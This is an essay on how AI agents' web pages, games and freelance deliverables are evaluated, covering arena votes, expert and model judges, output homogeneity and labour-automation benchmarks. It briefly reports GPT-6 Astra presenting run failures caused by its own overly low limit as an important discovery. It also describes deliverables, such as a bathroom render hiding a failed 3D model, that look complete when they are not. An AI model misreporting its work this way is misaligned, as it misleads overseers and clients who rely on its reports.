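In *Launch HN*, Design Arena team member grace77 described the site as "Hot or Not" for the AI era, after an early website where visitors rated photographs of strangers. The comparison is slightly unfair because Design Arena's voters can use the pages as well as look at them, but a single vote has to cover both appearance and function. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes the tested ability as anything needed to make an appealing application that works as the user intended. An attractive page with a broken button can beat a plain page that works, especially if the voter never tries the button.

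Voters notice when an app doesn't work at all. On WebDev Arena, they marked both apps as bad in 18% of votes, often because a model had tried to use a library that doesn't exist or written code that wouldn't compile. Smaller faults are easier to miss, like Devin's theme that had no effect or the iPhone app's useless sound switch.

A short visit doesn't show voters whether a page is accessible or its code is maintainable. A button without a text label may look clear, but a blind user whose screen reader reads the page aloud won't learn what it does. Voters also never have to add a feature to the page, which could reveal that its code is hard to maintain. Cursor's browser displayed pages legibly, but its code ranked among the least maintainable the analysts had seen. Code Arena's three criteria don't include maintainability, and accessibility counts only if voters consider it part of usability.

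Polish and length are harder to judge because they can be real merits. A longer page may be padded, or it may include the prices and opening hours that the visitor wanted. Analysts can estimate the effect of length from the votes by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(strength of a − strength of b + β × (length of a − length of b))))

A positive β means that voters tend to choose the longer of two pages by equally strong models. If a doubling of length were worth 0.4 on this scale, a page twice as long as its rival would win about 60% of votes between equally strong models. The calculation would show how much of a model's rating is associated with length, but not whether the extra material was useful. To test that, researchers would have to lengthen some pages without adding anything useful and see whether they won more votes.

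The best measurements of the difference between appeal and ability come from text. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on data from Chatbot Arena, it did much better on similar prompts but no better on an exam of academic knowledge. Web pages could show the same pattern, since developers have a reason to train for the votes. Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *Стартап Design Arena привлёк $7,9 млн на платформу* that Design Arena had reached $60 million in annual revenue from selling human preference data to model developers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June. Votes would do little to show whether a model trained on such data makes pages that people like better or has mainly learned the style that wins a quick comparison.

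### Comparisons by professional designers

In expert comparisons, the testers choose both the judges and the briefs, which removes two sources of uncertainty. *UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025) compared ten tools that turn text into apps. Each tool built a website for each of the same 30 prompts, and experts made more than 4,000 pairwise judgments of the 300 sites. A ranking method derived from TrueSkill, Microsoft's system for matching players in online games, turned these judgments into scores with confidence intervals.

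Each site appeared in about 27 judgments on average, enough to show fairly well what experts thought of it. But each tool made only one site per prompt, so the results can't separate a tool's usual quality on a prompt from a lucky or unlucky run.

Contra Labs' *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026) is a newer test with harder briefs and current models. In it, 68 professional designers cast 4,311 blind votes on work for 33 real client briefs, including a human-made design for each. An unreleased system called Gestalt came first with a 90% win rate, followed by the human designs at 74% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 73%. Based on the ratings, Gestalt would beat the human designs in about three out of four votes, but Fable 5.2 and the human designs are too close to rank.

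The reported margins, about four percentage points either way, understate the uncertainty about new briefs. They are roughly what one would expect if a competitor's 500 or so votes were all independent, but the votes are not independent because they concern at most a few dozen designs, one or more for each of the 33 briefs. If a model happened to suit several of those briefs, more votes on the same designs would not correct for it.

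Designers and the public mostly agree about the leading models. Nine models appear in both this benchmark and Code Arena's published November standings, and the two rankings put 28 of the 36 possible pairs (78%) in the same order. Five of the eight disagreements involve Gemini 4 Carbon, which ranked fourth on Code Arena and twelfth with the designers. The public ratings imply that it would win 42% of votes against Fable 5.2, while the designers' ratings imply 12%.

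Carbon's pages may appeal more to the public than to professionals. But Contra's briefs come from paying clients and are probably much more detailed than a typical visitor's request, and the two tests may have used different settings. Asking designers and ordinary visitors to vote on the same pages would show how much of the gap comes from the judges.

### Grading from screenshots and interaction

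Sixty-eight designers can't judge every new model as it comes out, so many benchmarks use model judges. *ArtifactsBench* (2025) has 1,825 tasks in nine areas, including web applications, games, simulations and SVG drawings. It runs each program in a sandbox and takes three screenshots during interaction. A model judge then scores the program against a checklist of ten dimensions written for that task, covering its appearance, behaviour and code quality. The benchmark uses two judges, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

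Three screenshots can show that a menu opened or a score changed, but not stuttering animation, a delay after each click or a fault on a screen that wasn't captured. You et al. used a more thorough method for their browser games. Their evaluator, an agent running GPT-5.4 in Codex, had up to two hours to use each game in a real browser. It had to support its verdict with evidence from the browser and could consult the source code only to diagnose problems. Such an agent can find a broken restart button that three screenshots would miss, but it takes far longer.

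*ArtifactsBench* reports that its ranking of models was 94.4% consistent with WebDev Arena's, which is based on public votes. In a separate study of 280 items, its model judges agreed with experts about which of two outputs was better up to 90.95% of the time. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement, so 91% is the rate expected from a judge that picks the expert's choice in about 82% of cases and guesses in the rest.

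### Agreeing on the ranking and on single pages

These two kinds of agreement can come apart. Suppose agents A and B each build a page for 100 briefs. People prefer A's page on 60 of them. A judge also prefers A's page on 60, but its choices on individual briefs have nothing to do with people's:

| | Judge prefers A | Judge prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer A | 36 | 24 |
| People prefer B | 24 | 16 |

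The model judge ranks the agents correctly and by the right margin, but its choices match people's on only 52 of the 100 briefs, barely better than chance. Someone could therefore use it to choose an agent, but not to choose between two pages.

Conversely, a judge can agree with people on most briefs and still rank two agents in the wrong order. Suppose people prefer agent A's page on 52 briefs and agent B's on 48, and the judge agrees with them on 90. If seven of the ten disagreements go against A and three go in its favour, the judge prefers A on only 48 briefs and ranks B first. So ninety per cent agreement on individual briefs is not enough to rank two close competitors, such as Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 on Code Arena.

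High agreement on rankings is easier to achieve when the models differ greatly. In the WebDev Arena standings that Vichare and colleagues published, the best model was 551 points ahead of the worst, a gap that predicts it would win 96% of votes between the two. Even a crude judge could rank those two correctly. Contra Labs reports a correlation of 0.94 between its rubric scores and designers' ratings, but this correlation also compares whole models, with win rates from 12% to 90%. It doesn't show how often the rubric gives the higher score to the design that a designer would prefer.

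You et al. found this difference in practice. Their evaluator broadly matched human reviewers on the share of games that were usable, but matching the reviewers' exact labels (excellent, usable or unusable) was much harder.

### Faults of model judges

A model judge that compares two outputs may favour whichever comes first. Testers can check for this by swapping the order and repeating the comparison, and can discard any verdict that changes. *ArtifactsBench* largely avoids the problem because its judges score each program separately against a checklist. People could have the same bias, but WebDev Arena's voters show hardly any overall, choosing the first app in 36.6% of votes and the second in 37.0%.

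Judges may also favor work from their own model family. A high score from a related judge doesn't prove this, since the work may simply be good. Evaluators can check by comparing the judge's scores with human ratings of the same pages. If a judge scores its own family's pages 8 points above the human ratings and everyone else's 3 points above, it favors its family by 5 points. Using a second judge from another company, as *ArtifactsBench* does, can expose such a difference but can't show which judge is right. In the game-rebuilding tests by Lu and colleagues, both judges ranked the systems identically, which is evidence against a family preference strong enough to change the order.

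Unstable scores affect single verdicts more than rankings. If a judge's scores for the same page vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, a single score could be wrong by 15 or 20 points. Over 1,825 tasks, however, random errors of this size would shift a model's average by only about 0.2 points. Averaging doesn't remove a judge's preference for one model family, because that error consistently favors the same models.

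Judges can be quite stable when their evidence is fixed, as Luo and colleagues found with game recordings. An evaluator that plays the game itself may take a different route each time, so its evidence and verdict can change. You and colleagues ran their evaluator once per game for the main results, so one unlucky session could decide a game's label.

### Disagreement as information

Contra Labs disputes that creative work has a correct preference for judges to match, which much of the above assumes. Its framework, as summarised by 0bytematt in *Contra Labs Framework*, separates convergence, where professionals share standards such as readable type and a working layout, from divergence, where they differ in taste and creative intent. Contra Labs argues that most benchmarks wrongly treat divergence as noise. Design Arena, which calls its matchups "a mirror, not a scoreboard", takes a similar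 view.

Average ratings can hide how strongly voters disagree. If two pages split the vote evenly, voters may not care which one they get, or half may love the first and half the second. The Bradley-Terry model gives the pages equal ratings in both cases. A client with a particular audience could safely choose either page in the first case, but should find out what that audience likes in the second.

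Researchers can test whether voters disagree because of taste or noise by showing the same people the same pair again some weeks later. If everyone repeats their original choice, the disagreement reflects stable tastes, but if many people switch, much of it came from inattention or indifference. For example, voters might split evenly on a pair, with 90% repeating their choice the second time. If each voter has a fixed chance of choosing the first page, that chance must be near 0 or 1 for most of them, because indifferent voters would repeat their choice only half the time.

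Differences in taste are a good reason not to force designers to agree about a bold colour scheme, and to report how votes divide as well as who won. But a booking form that loses the customer's details is faulty whatever the voter's taste, and a voter who preferred that page probably didn't try to book.

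## Originality and variety across repeated runs

A voter who compares two games can say which is better, but not whether either is original, because that depends on what else exists. Researchers usually call something creative only if it is both new and useful, as Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026) explain in *One Tool, One Taste?*. For a game, being useful mostly means being enjoyable, which voters can judge by playing it.

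A game can be new to the world, meaning it differs from earlier games, or new for the agent, meaning it differs from the agent's other outputs. Suppose an agent answers every request for a relaxing game with the same puzzle about lighting lanterns. Each user gets a charming game they have never seen before, and nobody notices the repetition until users compare games.

### Repetition in written answers

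Most of the evidence on repetition comes from text. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. They chose 100 and had each of 25 models answer every one 50 times. To measure how similar the answers were, they converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity between embeddings. The score is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same meaning and close to 0 for unrelated texts.

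In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

Randomly paired answers had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but most of those pairs answered different requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, made a fairer comparison using Jiang and colleagues' data. They paired answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% scored above 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues reported passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the repetition is real but much smaller than the comparison with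 random pairs suggests.

Models favour some ideas heavily. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 2,150 of the original metaphors about time and found that 90% used a river. People might also choose a river, since the metaphor is ancient, but neither team had a reliable set of human answers for comparison. Stories provide a better comparison. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found that stories by people were less alike than stories by the same model.

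### Counting distinct answers

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts how many different answers a user would get, which an average similarity doesn't show. It sampled ten answers to each of 1,100 prompts and used a classifier to group answers that were functionally equivalent, meaning that a user who had seen one would gain little from seeing another. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one answer. The classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 test pairs, so the counts are approximate.

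GPT-4o gave 2.88 distinct answers in ten on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76. The tiny Llama 3.2 1B gave 6.74, but many of them were poor. Zhang and colleagues therefore also calculated a score for usefulness:

usefulness = (1 − p) / (1 − p^k) × (q₁ + p·q₂ + p²·q₃ + … + p^(k−1)·q_k)

Here k is the number of answers and q is an answer's quality from 1 to 10, or zero if it repeats an earlier one. The patience p, set here at 0.8, is the chance that the user asks for another answer after seeing one. GPT-4o scored 3.27 and the small Llama 2.81, even though GPT-4o gave fewer than half as many distinct answers.

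Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the prompts, and as a group they gave more varied answers than most of the models. This result compares eight people with one model answering repeatedly. As Zhang and colleagues point out, one person asked again and again for the best car will probably keep naming the same one.

### Whether newer models vary more

Most published NoveltyBench scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025. Inspect Evals' *NoveltyBench*, a UK government version of the test, reports a score only for GPT-4o mini, which averaged 2.62 distinct answers in December 2025. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) compares models on several creativity tests, but its table has no NoveltyBench score for Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

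Newer models still seem to repeat themselves on other measures. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, followed five model families from 2024 to 2026 using 25 measures of content, wording and layout. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Differences between models grew on 14 of 21.

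Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, found instead that answers from different companies' models were converging. They used embeddings to compare 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On requests for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance between the models' answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the requests from Jiang and colleagues, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. The two studies are compatible because answers can become more similar in general meaning while their wording and layout grow further apart.

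The trend may also be reversing for some models. *The One-Word Census* (2026) scored 105 models on how unusual their one-word answers were. Claude models became steadily more conventional up to Opus 4.5, which scored lowest of all at 1.00, but Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98.

### Web pages

These results are for text, and Zhang and colleagues excluded requests for code when they selected prompts from real users. *Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026) provides some separate evidence for web pages. Fifteen models designed pages for 80 pairs of briefs. The two briefs in each pair had the same purpose but were for different kinds of business. A program scored how much any two designs differed, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different.

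Designs by different models for the same brief had an average difference score of 0.592, where higher means less alike, compared with 0.764 between a human design and a model's. Two designs by the same model for a pair of briefs scored 0.581, compared with 0.902 for human designs. All the models met over 90% of the briefs' requirements, so their pages were acceptable but too similar.

The second gap may be overstated. Several designers made the human pages, so two human pages could differ because different people made them, while each model's pages were compared with other pages by the same model. The designers could also adapt published designs, and nobody prompted the models for variety. All the researchers work for Kombai, which sells AI design tools.

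GPT-6 Astra's designs differed most from other models' designs, at 0.646, but least from one another, at 0.472. Someone who saw only one Astra page beside other models' pages would probably think Astra was the most original model, because a single page can't show how similar its designs are to one another. A model can also easily produce unusual designs by ignoring the brief. Seed 1.6 Flash scored 0.810 for originality, higher than the human designs, but met only 73.7% of the requirements.

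Boussioux and colleagues studied 73 websites that graduate students had made with AI tools, mainly the website builder Lovable. Each site was for a different business, and the grading rewarded "creative and original design that avoids generic AI aesthetics". By one measure, the sites were equivalent to about 12 distinct designs. The most common layout, a large banner above a grid of identical cards, appeared on 21 sites, including those of a barber and two IT firms. But the students had been given the same lectures and examples, and the researchers had no comparable sites made without AI, so the tools may not be the main cause of the similarity.

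### Programs and games

Some programming tests measure creativity directly. The NeoCoder test, which is included in *CreativityPrism* (2025), forbids common techniques for solving a problem one after another, such as loops and then sorting. It checks that the program still works and counts the techniques that no human solver had used on that problem. *CreativeBench* (2026) multiplies a solution's correctness by its distance from baseline solutions, so a program that fails scores zero, however unusual it is.

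Models differ widely in how often they repeat code. In *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), seven models each revised a program over 300 steps. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 unique programs, while GPT-5 Mini produced up to 301. But different code can still reflect the same idea. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes research agents that kept editing different lines while increasingly attempting the same kind of change.

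There is much less evidence for complete, playable games. *CreativeGame* (2026) asserts that a single request for a creative game tends to produce generic templates such as Pong clones, but does not measure this. The closest data are for games described in text. In *CriticaLLM* (2026), each model wrote 200 plots for a role-playing game, and their average similarity was above 0.7 for every model, though much of that similarity was unavoidable because the theme and main characters were fixed. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) found that all ten new negotiation games generated from one prompt were about a construction project.

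These studies give reason to suspect that an agent given the same brief ten times will build similar games, but they don't show it. An agent that works for hours makes many more decisions than a model writing a paragraph. Those decisions could make its games differ, or the agent could habitually settle on the same design.

### Copying from existing games

A game that differs from all the agent's other games may still be a copy of someone else's. NeoCoder can check for this because it has a record of how people solved each problem. Games are harder to compare, since two games can look different and play the same. For example, comparing screenshots would make the steampunk version of Battle Drones look far more original than it is.

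Comparing code can misjudge originality, because two unrelated games may share a physics library, and an agent can copy a game's rules in entirely new code. Comparing the words in texts has a similar problem. Saakyan (2026), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, found that model judges' novelty ratings matched expert writers' preferences better than a measure based on overlapping words did.

Many game benchmarks don't try to detect copying, and some reward it. Lu and colleagues asked agents to rebuild existing games, and *AAAWorld* (2026) rates generated games by how much of a reference game's quality they achieve. Lu and colleagues' method could be adapted to measure copying. A tester would ask an agent for an original game and check how many features it shares with each game in a large catalogue. The tester would have to give little weight to features common to a whole genre, such as jumping or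 collecting coins.

### Ten games from each of two agents

Suppose two agents each make ten games from the same brief, and players rate every game from 1 to 10. Agent A makes ten polished variants of one idea. Eight score 8 and two score 7. Agent B has six ideas, with these ratings:

- an orchard puzzle: 9 and 6
- a game about tree rings: 7 and 5
- a squirrel chase: 7
- a logging simulator: 4 and 3
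- a card game: 5 and 2
- a quiz: 2

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Best game | 8 | 9 |
| Average rating | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Distinct ideas | 1 | 6 |
| Distinct ideas with a game rated 7 or more | 1 | 3 |
| NoveltyBench usefulness, averaged over all orders | 1.7 | 3.7 |

Agent B would win a contest that compared each agent's best game, and Agent A would win a benchmark that averaged the ratings. A studio looking for several ideas to develop should prefer Agent B, which made three good games, though that count depends on the cutoff, and each agent has only one if a good game must be rated at least 8.

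Agent A is the better choice for someone who wants a single game, because all of its games score at least 7, while only three in ten of Agent B's do. If one in ten of Agent B's runs produces a 9, a user would need to run it seven times for a better-than-even chance of getting one.

In the usefulness formula, a patience of zero means the user sees only one game, and Agent A scores 7.8 to Agent B's 5.0. Agent B scores higher once the chance that the user asks for another game passes about 40%. But in this example the formula gives no credit for a better version of an earlier idea. Battle Drones went from boring to fun without changing its basic idea, and Willison is unlikely to have considered the fun version worthless.

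### When one good result is enough

Many users want only one good result. A bakery needs one website, and its customers won't mind if a dentist in another city has the same layout. Boussioux and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer typical designs at first sight and come to prefer unusual ones only after repeated exposure. If so, the quick public votes on web pages may favour familiar designs.

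Users can also get more variety by changing how they ask. Zhang and colleagues found that telling a model to give unique answers helped only a little. When they kept earlier answers in the conversation and asked for something different, three leading models produced answers about as varied as those of the eight people. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems and concluded that models can write varied work but don't by default. Unusual requests brought them closer to human variety.

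The same approach works for some of the things agents build. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) produced more varied web pages by choosing design attributes at random before generating each page. *InfiniteWeb* (2026) used screenshots of real websites as references, and *Mortar* (2026) evolved a varied set of game mechanics by searching through a model's suggestions. In the study of negotiation games, revising the prompt was enough to produce scenarios other than construction projects.

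A person can also supply the original idea, as Toumbourou's nephew did with his villains and family heroes. The finished game is then good evidence of what the agent can do with someone else's idea, but weak evidence that it could have thought of one itself. This matters more if, as Willison thinks, fresh concepts are now harder to come by than working games.

People don't always supply that variety. Boussioux and colleagues recorded nine of the students at work and used an AI model to classify what they said. Originality counted towards the students' grades, but only 3.4% of their 440 spoken judgments about the websites mentioned it.

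## Paid freelance projects and the step to general competence

Many people who commission creative work need only one good result, and freelance marketplaces show what they ask for and what they pay. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from such work. Clients had already paid people to do the projects, so nobody designed them to suit an agent. Most of the team came from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and Scale AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers.

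### From a client's brief to an automation rate

The 240 projects came from 358 verified freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. They cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, game development, video animation and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, any files the client supplied and the work the professional delivered. One project is a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, for which the client supplied only a recorded voiceover.

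Scale AI chose freelance work because each project has a clear brief, price and deliverable. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. Some projects took far longer, which raised the mean to 28.9 hours.

Human evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* also describes the standard as work that a paying client would accept. This second standard could be slightly more lenient, since a client might accept a design a little worse than the professional's. Either way, the rate gives no partial credit, so a good animation with the wrong soundtrack can count the same as submitting nothing.

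At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* gives 2.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7% for GPT-5, or five and four projects respectively. The Washington Post (2026) reported that nearly one in five submissions had basic technical problems such as corrupt files. One client wanted a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and short videos showing their design. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet made poor models, and Manus made none.

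By July 2026, the best rate was about six times higher:

| Agent | Results published | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 1.7% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 2.1% | 5 |
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | before July 2026 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |

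Early reports, including Clark's *Import AI 464* (2026), gave Fable 5 the top rate, 16.1%. The Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (2026) explains in *AI打工大排行* that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects. If Fable 5 had failed all of the remaining 22 projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. The later figure of 15.8% is consistent with 38 successes in 240 projects.

Some of the improvement since Opus 4.6 may have come from the harness. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and, where needed, a powerful graphics processor. A second agent criticised each deliverable, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 had otherwise similar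 setups, so the difference between their results is better evidence of progress in the models.

If the projects were a random sample of similar freelance work, Fable 5's true success rate would probably lie between 12% and 21%. These results are much better evidence about a range of tasks than any single showcase. They are still little evidence about any one kind of work, because 240 projects in 23 categories average only about ten per category. An agent that succeeded on two out of ten game projects could have a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. The results predate Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, which would probably do better.

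### A convincing picture of a bathroom

One architecture client asked for a floor plan of an apartment and realistic images of its redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive bathroom picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was a malformed shape with no surface detail. Anyone who saw only the picture would have credited the agent with 3D modelling that it hadn't done.

An automated judge can miss the same kind of failure. The Center for AI Safety built an agent to open both sets of files in professional software and decide whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers set its threshold so that its acceptance rate for four earlier agents matched human evaluators' rate of 3.3%. When they applied it to two newer models, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.25% and 8.33%.

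The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But its threshold, tuned on older and mostly poor work, was too lenient for newer work. The researchers think this is because inspecting a 3D project takes the same computer skills that the agents lack when they build one. A developer relying on this judge would have thought GPT-5.5 was nearly three times as successful as it was. Calibration can therefore become outdated when a new model comes out, even if people have checked it.

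### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

Software can also look finished when it isn't. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared two ways of judging the same code. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model running in a basic harness, 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken human maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent couldn't see the tests that the original human authors had written, and its code passed all of them in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points).

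METR staff then reviewed one run on each of 15 issues and asked whether the project could merge the code into its main version without substantial extra work. None of the 15 qualified, including four that had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three broke the project's rules on formatting or data types. METR estimated that fixing code that had passed the tests would take a person 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original work took.

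Four passing runs are a very small sample. Even if half of the agent's passing code were usable, all four runs would be unusable about one time in 16. The reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers, and METR notes that both projects have especially high standards because hundreds of people contribute to them. A birthday game that nobody will extend doesn't need the same documentation. Whether code is good enough depends on its intended use, and a test suite usually checks only part of what that use requires.

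The result is also old, but a more recent test suggests that real company code is still hard for agents. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (September 2026) tested agents on private code licensed from companies, with tasks such as calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system. The best performer, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, resolved 38.8% of runs. Leading models had already scored over 80% on the public SWE-bench Verified. There are only ten private tasks, and they may be harder, so these scores don't show how much of the gap comes from models' familiarity with public code.

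### Performance and competence

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky made the distinction well known in 1965 by separating a speaker's knowledge of a language from the slips that tiredness or distraction can cause. If a tired speaker muddles a sentence, that is poor evidence that they don't know the grammar.

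An agent's performance on a task can understate or overstate its ability. An agent that designs a good 3D object but saves a corrupt file has failed for a reason that has little to do with design. GPT-5.5 produced a good picture of a bathroom without showing the modelling skill the client needed. General competence requires more than an underlying ability, because the agent must also use that ability reliably across a range of tasks.

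When a person does something impressive, others can usually infer that the person has related skills. Certain skills normally come together in people, either because one depends on the other or because people learn them together, but an agent may have one without the other. For example, a person who could build the raccoon heist game would almost certainly have noticed the black spheres over the raccoons' heads, but Codex missed them.

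The freelance projects show this at a larger scale. If the same tasks were hard for agents and people, agents' success rate would fall as the time a professional needed rose. The Center for AI Safety found that the rate rose slightly instead. It reports that agents still could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game in July, though both can be quick for a skilled person. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours. The time a person needs is a better guide to difficulty for agents within software, where METR mainly uses it.

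A model can have one skill and lack another that sounds similar. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by October, the best models were winning over 90% of their runs of the strategy game *Slay the Spire* at its base difficulty. A person who plays it that well could probably also test a simple action game, but a model might not be able to, because an action game doesn't give the player unlimited time to think between moves, as *Slay the Spire* does.

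People also learn from making things, so a designer's first good game is some reason to expect a better second one. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) describes a test in which models repeatedly played a complex board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, and showed little evidence of learning from experience. An agent's good run doesn't by itself make the next run better, though an operator can save notes and give them to the agent next time.

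### What correlated benchmarks add

Success on one task is still some evidence of how a model will do on others. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on many, and Epoch AI uses this pattern to combine many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Statisticians often describe this pattern with a common factor, a general level that influences every score. In its simplest form,

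score on one kind of task = λ × general level + specific part

Here every quantity is in standard deviations from the average model. The loading λ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the task is linked to the general level. The specific part covers everything else, including luck and skills particular to that task. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two kinds of task is the product of their loadings.

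Suppose office work has a loading of 0.9 and making games has a loading of 0.6. Their correlation is then 0.54, so a model that is 2 standard deviations above average at games should be about 1.1 above average at office work. This prediction is useful but very uncertain, with a 95% range from about 0.6 below average to 2.7 above it. If games also had a loading of 0.9, the correlation would be 0.81 and the prediction would be much more precise.

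Recent evidence supports the idea that abilities improve together. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI performance on more than 6,000 work tasks. Models mostly improved steadily across many tasks at once, with few sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks. The tasks were all text-based, but if the pattern also holds for agents that build things, a big improvement at games makes improvement elsewhere more likely. However, broad improvement over time doesn't show that the best model at one task is the best at another.

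That distinction matters most when comparing today's leading models, which are all strong. If two tests have a correlation of 0.9 across all models, the correlation falls to about 0.57 in a group whose scores on the first test are a third as spread out. Specific strengths then account for more of the differences between the models in that group.

In Epoch's figures, reported in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra led the overall index by 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164 and set a record of 170 on the mathematics version. On the software version, it trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first on a test covering 11 fields, from law to chip design, but considered it bad at software engineering.

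Rankings can even change between two versions of one test. GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Mercor, which sells evaluations and training data, has extended it with new tasks. Five leading models scored between 13 and 27 points lower on the extended version than on the public one. Claude Fable 5 ranked last of the five on the public version, with 78.6%, and first on the extended one, with 65.3%. The new tasks may be harder, and some models may have been better prepared for the public ones. The comparison also covers only the five models that lead the extended list, and selecting them that way itself weakens the correlation between the two scores.

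### High scores and real work

Correlations reflect how models rank against one another, so a model can lead on every test and still fail at most of what an employer needs. To examine this, Epoch AI tried to automate some of its own jobs. It gave six models 11 tasks from its regular work, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Graders used the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee.

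In *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They counted this as failure because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The remaining 35% may also be the harder part. In a pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing.

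The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. On one design task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while an Epoch designer's version was clean and simple. The same model led the software version of Epoch's index, so strong coding results can be limited evidence of design ability.

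Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models on 17 November in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees, though they included the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 eight days earlier, and *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported its index score as 174, a record.

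These tests come from one organisation with demanding standards, and they understate what agents can already do there. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If evaluators drop each task once agents can do it, the remaining tasks will always make agents look inadequate. A fairer measure of automation would keep the solved tasks and weight every task by its share of the job.

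Freelance projects are more self-contained than most jobs, where a worker has to find out what is needed and deal with changing requests. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests to track real usefulness. But they argue that even high scores wouldn't show that agents could take over whole professions.

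### Whether creative tests follow the common factor

Performance on creative tests does seem to follow general ability at a coarse level. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied for first place on Epoch's index. The same two models topped Design Arena's November list of agents, and both did well at rebuilding games. Models that can't write working code rarely make good games or web pages, so some relationship is almost guaranteed.

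The relationship is weaker among strong models. Fable 5.2 had the record index score but came third on Design Arena, behind both of them. Even two tests of design can give different results for the same model, as when the public and professional designers disagreed about Gemini 4 Carbon.

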